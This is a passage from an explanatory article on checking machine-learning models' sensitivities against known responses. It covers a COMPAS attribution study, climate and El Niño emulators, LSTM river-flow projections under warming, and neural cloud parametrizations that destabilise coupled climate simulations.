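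In October 2026, Xiong and Gao (*Technical Report*) applied the measure to COMPAS, a well-known dataset of records on 7,214 criminal defendants. Their graph has arrows from age, race and sex to the number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and reoffending within two years. It also has arrows from prior offences and the charge to reoffending. They estimated each relationship with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and then repeated the analysis with a simpler graph and with linear models.

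| Variable | Main analysis | Priors and charge removed from the graph | Linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.034 |
| Race | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.004 |
| Sex | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| All three together | 0.166 | 0.123 | 0.040 |

Age ranks first in every column, followed by race and then sex. The sizes of the scores are much less certain. Switching to linear models cuts the score for race to less than a tenth, so an argument about *how much* race explains would depend mostly on the choice of learner.

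The fall in the score for age, from 0.128 to 0.090, must come from estimation error or from the comonotonicity assumption, which pairs up a person's possible outcomes differently in the two graphs. Xiong and Gao take it as a sign that much of age's influence passes through prior offences and the charge. But the score is meant to include every route from age to reoffending, and Gao and Zhao prove that leaving out intermediate variables doesn't change the score of a variable at the top of the graph.

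They also split the defendants by age. Sex explained 0.103 of the variation among those under 25 and less than 0.03 in the older groups, while the share explained by race rose from 0.035 in the youngest group to 0.100 in those over 45. They list resampling the data as future work, so readers can't yet tell how much of this pattern is due to chance.

The results explain variation in the defendants' recorded reoffending, under an assumed graph. They do not explain the commercial tool, also called COMPAS, that scores these defendants' risk of reoffending. To find out how that tool responds to a defendant's age, an analyst would have to change the age and run the tool again.

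## What happens when sensitivities are checked against known responses?

Nobody can rerun a real day with drier air, so it is hard to tell whether a weather network responds correctly to that change. With a simulated system, researchers can make the same change in the simulation and in a network trained on its data, then compare the responses. The exact response of a real river or storm is unknown, but physics limits which responses are plausible.

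Most of these tests use emulators. An emulator predicts a system's next state from its current one, then uses that prediction as the next input, so it can produce a simulation of any length. Its one-step response is the change in the next state when one variable changes and the others stay fixed. Its many-step response also includes the resulting changes in the other variables.

The two can differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose a variable keeps 90% of its value at each step and receives random noise with a standard deviation of 1:

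x_(t+1) = 0.9x_t + noise

An emulator has learned a coefficient of 0.95 instead of 0.9. Its typical one-step forecast error is only 0.7% above the lowest possible. If we lower x by 1, the response after one step is also close, at −0.95 instead of −0.90. After 20 steps, however, it is −0.36 instead of −0.12. If we subtract 0.1 from x at every step, the true system settles 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 lower, while the emulator settles 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2 lower. If the learned coefficient were above 1, any disturbance would grow without limit.

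With several variables, a matrix J of local slopes replaces the single coefficient. The response to a small perturbation h after n steps is approximately

Δ_n ≈ J_(n−1) × … × J_1 × J_0 × h

A one-step perturbation test measures only J_0, so it can miss errors that build up in the product.

A long simulation would reveal the faulty coefficient of 0.95, because the emulator's values would spread about 40% too widely. Researchers therefore often check an emulator's long-run statistics as well as its forecasts. But an emulator can pass both checks and still respond wrongly to a change in an input.

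### A three-variable climate

Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, used three equations that imitate the structure of a climate model. With the values from the first test, the variables change at these rates:

- x_1: −2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2
- x_2: −x_1 − x_1² − 0.6x_2 + noise
- x_3: −x_1 − 0.4x_3 + noise

Falasca simulated 10 million steps of 0.01 time units with no outside forcing and trained two emulators on the result. One was linear, and the other added a small neural network for the nonlinear part. Both included random noise.

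In the first test, Falasca gave x_1 a small push at the start and compared the later states with those of unpushed runs. A single pair of runs would show little because of the noise, so Falasca used 100,000 runs and measured the changes in their mean and variance. The neural emulator matched the changes in the mean and nearly matched those in the variance. The linear emulator reproduced the general shape of the mean response, with its largest error in x_2, but its variance didn't change.

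A linear model can't do any better on variance. If two runs receive the same noise, the difference between them depends only on the size of the push, so every run shifts by the same amount and the spread doesn't change. In the true system, the term x_1x_2 makes the effect of a push on x_1 depend on x_2, so the shift varies between runs.

In a second test, the forcing on x_1 increased slowly over 2,500 steps. The neural emulator again tracked all three variables well, although its training data included no forced runs.

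The equations also show that a variable's response to a push depends heavily on how the other variables react. Suppose we drop the two nonlinear terms and push x_1 upwards at a constant 0.1 per time unit. x_1 settles 0.05 higher if x_2 and x_3 are held fixed, but only 0.016 higher if they are free to react, because both fall and pull x_1 back. In the second case, x_3 falls by 0.041, which is more than x_1 rises.

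The emulator's good predictions came with a good response here partly because it was trained on every variable and a practically unlimited record. The noise probably helped too, since it kept the variables from always changing together, so the training data included many of the combinations that were later used in the test.

### When part of the system is hidden

Falasca then made x_2 and x_3 much faster than x_1 and trained new emulators on x_1 alone. This is closer to real climate data, which never include every variable. Falasca argues that only x_1 could work on its own, because the combined effect of two fast variables on a slow one looks like noise. An emulator of x_2 alone could not use noise to represent the slow variable that drives x_2.

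Even with the right variable, the results depended on the kind of noise. The first emulator, which added noise of constant size, didn't reproduce the distribution of x_1 accurately. Its mean response faded too slowly, and it missed the change in variance. The second emulator, whose noise varied in size with x_1, matched the distribution much better and showed roughly the right change in variance, but its responses also faded too slowly.

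In this version's equations, x_2 contributes (0.2 + x_1) × x_2 to the rate of change of x_1. The same fluctuation in x_2 therefore has more effect when x_1 is high, so the noise has to vary.

The slow fading came from memory in the hidden variables, which carry some influence from one step to the next. An emulator given only the current x_1 can't account for that influence. Averaging x_1 over blocks of ten steps before training removed most of this problem, because the past values of x_2 and x_3 affect them for only a few steps. The emulator with varying noise then came close to the true variance response.

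Comparing only the mean responses would have made the two kinds of noise look equally good. The second emulator also shows that matching a system's long-run distribution doesn't guarantee the right response.

### From three variables to the ocean surface

Falasca also tried the realistic problem of how the pattern of sea-surface temperature affects the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it emits. The training data were 600 years of monthly output from a physical climate model with constant carbon dioxide. The emulator used 20 numbers to describe the ocean surface, each giving the strength of one large-scale pattern, and one more number for the global energy balance.

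Falasca used the emulator to predict the energy balance a month ahead from sea-surface temperatures in two runs of the same climate model, one with rising carbon dioxide and one with quadrupled carbon dioxide. After a correction for the direct effect of carbon dioxide, the balance in the rising run fell by 0.043 watts per square metre a year in the climate model and by 0.034 in the emulator. With the slow changes removed, the emulator's yearly values had correlations of 0.70 and 0.74 with the climate model's.

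This is a good result for an emulator trained only on an unforced climate, but it tests one-step responses. The climate model supplied the ocean temperatures throughout, so errors in the emulator's own ocean could not build up. Falasca chose monthly averages partly because the atmosphere adjusts to a change in the ocean surface within about 20 days, so most of the effect occurs within one step. The variance responses changed when Falasca refitted the noise, and he left them out of the paper.

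Larger emulators have had mixed results on the same problem. Falasca reports that Van Loon and colleagues warmed separate regions of the sea surface in ACE2, an AI emulator of the atmosphere trained on the ERA5 reanalysis, and found that the energy balance responded by the wrong amounts. Wu and colleagues later showed that the problem can be dealt with in this case. Falasca concludes that small emulators built for one question are a valuable alternative to general ones. That seems reasonable, but Wu and colleagues' result suggests that large emulators can be corrected, at least for responses that someone has thought to test.

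### Six variables, with and without constraints

An emulator can also fail a response test after passing every ordinary check. Falasca and Zanna (2026) showed this in *Physics constraints and response validation in discrete-time reduced-order modeling* with the Charney–DeVore model, six equations for large-scale winds flowing over mountains. They added noise, simulated 10 million steps without forcing and trained three emulators.

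The first was an ordinary neural network. The second had a physical constraint:

x_(t+1) = F + M Q(x_t) x_t + noise

Here F is a constant vector, M is a fixed matrix, and Q is a rotation that depends on the current state. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the nonlinear part can move energy between variables but can't create any. The true equations of many fluids have this property. In the three-variable system, for example, the term x_1x_2 adds energy to x_1 at the same rate as −x_1² removes it from x_2.

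The third emulator also had a causal constraint. Falasca and Zanna estimated from the unforced data which variables directly affect which others within one step, and added a penalty for any other dependence:

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (∂f_k/∂x_j)²

The sum covers the pairs where x_j seems to have no direct effect on x_k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For this system, the estimate found all the true links and no false ones.

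All three emulators had similarly small training errors, ran stably without forcing, and reproduced the system's long-run statistics. But after a small push to one variable, the ordinary network became unstable, while the two constrained ones followed the true response well.

The push may not be the only reason for the instability. The response tests used a million runs, so after ten steps each, they had already covered as many steps in total as the single unforced simulation. This gave a rare failure far more chances to appear. Either way, one long stable simulation was not enough to show that the network would stay stable when perturbed.

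Next, Falasca and Zanna applied a constant push to each of the six variables in turn, equal to that variable's standard deviation. They left out the ordinary network because it had already failed. When they pushed the sixth variable, the true system took about 40 time units to settle into a new state. Both constrained emulators stayed stable and predicted the change well. Across all six experiments, the emulator with both constraints had the smaller error in the long-run response. The causal penalty acts only on one-step slopes, but correcting those slopes improved the response thousands of steps later.

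Constraints don't always make such a difference. In a second system, a 20-variable version of the Lorenz-96 equations, all three emulators responded accurately to a small push and differed only under one roughly ten times the size of the system's natural variations. The ordinary network remained stable this time, but its errors were much larger. The causal constraint mainly improved the variance, even though the estimated links included a false one and missed two real ones.

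### Estimating the true response without an experiment

For the real climate, nobody can make the push. Falasca and Zanna instead estimate the response from natural fluctuations, using the fluctuation–dissipation theorem from statistical physics. If the variables follow a roughly normal distribution, the matrix of mean responses after t steps is

R_t = C_t C⁻¹

where C is the covariance matrix of the variables and C_t is their covariance with their own values t steps earlier. In the one-variable example, the covariance after t steps is 0.9^t times the variance, so R_t is 0.9^t, exactly the response to a push of 1. In both idealised systems, a more general version of this estimate closely matched the results of real pushes.

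They then used it to check an emulator of El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. They reduced 792 months of ocean records to ten patterns of surface temperature and ten of sea-surface height. Because the record was too short to identify the causal links reliably, they used only the physical constraint.

The emulator's responses agreed well with the estimate when summed over three months, but only in broad pattern when summed over twelve. The emulator underestimated the influence of the subtropical North Pacific, probably because that influence depends on winds, which weren't among its variables. Agreement improved considerably when Falasca and Zanna added terms that carry information from earlier months.

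The paper calls the estimate methodologically independent of the emulator. The calculations do differ, but both use the same short record and the same 20 numbers, so a hidden cause could distort both in the same way. The paper also gives responses added up over ten years, but these come from the emulator alone because the estimate becomes too noisy after about a year.

### Rivers in a warmer climate

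A network can also respond wrongly even when its own predictions aren't fed back into it. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, tested networks that predict daily river flow from the weather in 212 river basins around the Great Lakes. They trained the networks on data from 141 basins from 2000 to 2010, and kept the other 71 basins and later years up to 2017 for testing.

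The main network was an LSTM, which carries information from one day to the next. It predicted historical flows better than three conventional models that track water through soil and snow. On the basins left out of its training, its median score was above 0.71, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.54 to 0.58 for conventional models taken from nearby basins.

The researchers then added 4 °C to every day's temperature and left rain and snowfall unchanged. They also updated potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water the air could draw from well-watered ground, using two formulas. Hamon relies on temperature, while Priestley–Taylor also uses the energy available from sunlight. The two give similar values for the past, but Hamon's estimate rises much more under warming, and earlier studies found that it exaggerates the drying.

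| Model | Median fall in average flow, Hamon | Median fall in average flow, Priestley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| Three conventional models | 17–25% | 6–9% |
| LSTM | Similar to the conventional models | 20% |

The LSTM predicted almost the same loss of water with either formula. It had apparently learned to use temperature to estimate evaporation, which works as long as warm days are also sunny.

The true response to 4 °C of warming is unknown, so comparison with conventional models is an imperfect test. For low flows, some conventional models show an increase with warming and others a decrease. The evidence on average flow is stronger because it doesn't rely only on those models. A network that responds almost identically to two very different changes in potential evapotranspiration can't be using that input properly.

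Training on more places didn't solve the problem. Another LSTM was trained on 531 basins across the United States, including much warmer climates, but predicted a median fall in flow of 25%. It took sunlight as an input instead of potential evapotranspiration. To find out why it erred, Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of basins with nearly equal precipitation. A basin 4 °C warmer than its partner had about 20% less flow, close to the network's prediction, but it also had about 9% more sunlight and about 20% higher potential evapotranspiration. Warming a basin by 4 °C without changing its sunlight raises potential evapotranspiration by only about 11.5%.

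So the network predicted roughly what we would expect from moving to a warmer, sunnier basin, but the test was about warming the same basin without changing its sunlight.

A physical constraint helped only when it addressed the right process. One network could not release more water than it received, but it still responded too little to the choice of formula for potential evaporation. A second network had the same constraint and also limited evaporation to the potential amount. Like the conventional models, it lost much less water with the Priestley–Taylor formula than with Hamon's. Its accuracy on past flows was close to the LSTM's.

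### Clouds that feed back on the wind

The network's output did not affect the weather in the river test, but in a climate model the predictions for one moment help determine the next, so a wrong sensitivity can reinforce itself.

A climate model's grid cells are usually too large to represent individual storm clouds, so the model needs a formula for their combined effect. Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, replaced that formula with a neural network. The network used the temperature and humidity at every height in a column of air to predict how fast clouds and other small-scale processes would heat and moisten each level. The training data came from 80 days of a detailed simulation of a water-covered planet, averaged over squares 160 km wide.

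The network had been trained to remain stable in a single column with prescribed winds. When it was connected to a model that calculates the winds, the simulation developed extreme storms and crashed within days.

The problem, shown by the network's local slopes, was that its predictions at every height were very sensitive to humidity near 200 millibars, about 12 km up. For each gram of water added per kilogram of air there, the network predicted drying of more than 10 grams per kilogram a day at all the lower levels. This is a slope per unit, not the effect of a realistic change, because air at that height is so cold that it usually holds less than a tenth of a gram of vapour per kilogram. Even so, the dependence made little physical sense, because storms grow mainly from the air below.

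Storms carry water up to that level, so high humidity there is a good sign that it is raining. The network used this *effect* of rain to predict rain. On recorded data this improves the predictions, but in a coupled simulation it creates a loop:

1. A little extra moisture appears high in the air.
2. The network predicts more rain and heating.
3. The heating strengthens the rising air.
4. The rising air carries more moisture upwards, and the cycle repeats.

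With prescribed winds, the air can't respond to the heating, so the feedback between them is missing. In the one-variable example, a disturbance that shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step is down to 0.5% of its original size after 50 steps. If feedback from the wind adds another 0.2 at each step, the factor becomes 1.1, and the disturbance grows to 117 times its original size in 50 steps.

Brenowitz and Bretherton retrained the network without humidity inputs from above roughly the 450-millibar level or temperature inputs from above roughly the 225-millibar level. The sensitivity of its moistening predictions fell roughly tenfold, and the coupled simulation ran for up to 100 days without crashing. It also forecast temperature and humidity with about half the error of a version that had no formula for small-scale clouds. Although the simulation stayed stable, its net rainfall in the tropics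 was 40% too weak after about ten days.

### Predicting a crash from one-step slopes

Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, tried to predict such crashes without running the full model. They coupled the network's local slopes to simplified equations for atmospheric waves, so that the winds could respond, and calculated which waves would grow. They imitated removing an input by setting its slopes to zero.

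| Upper-air inputs kept | Speed of the fastest growing wave | Full coupled simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s | No result given |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | No result given |
| Neither | 1 m/s | Stable |

"Fastest" refers to how fast a growing wave travels. Their rule is that waves are dangerous if they both grow and travel faster than 5 m/s, while growing waves that stay in place don't cause a crash. In the network with all its inputs, one wave grew at 1.29 per day, a rate that makes a disturbance about 2,300 times as large over the six days the coupled simulation lasted. The calculation suggests that removing only humidity or only temperature would not have been enough, although full simulations checked only two of the four cases for these networks.

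Another set of networks came from a climate model with small cloud simulations inside each of its cells. One ran stably for years, but a similar one crashed within 15 days in every coupled simulation, and the same remedy, removing the upper-air inputs, didn't help. Brenowitz and colleagues suspect an imperfect fit to the training data in this case, rather than a confusion of cause and effect.

The exact slopes of these networks were also misleading, because they varied so erratically with small changes in the input that even the stable network appeared to produce growing waves faster than 300 m/s. The researchers therefore made many copies of an input, changed each value by a small random percentage and averaged the slopes over the copies before calculating the waves. The averaged slopes describe how the network responds over a small region instead of at a single point, which is closer to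 the conditions in a simulation, where every variable keeps changing.
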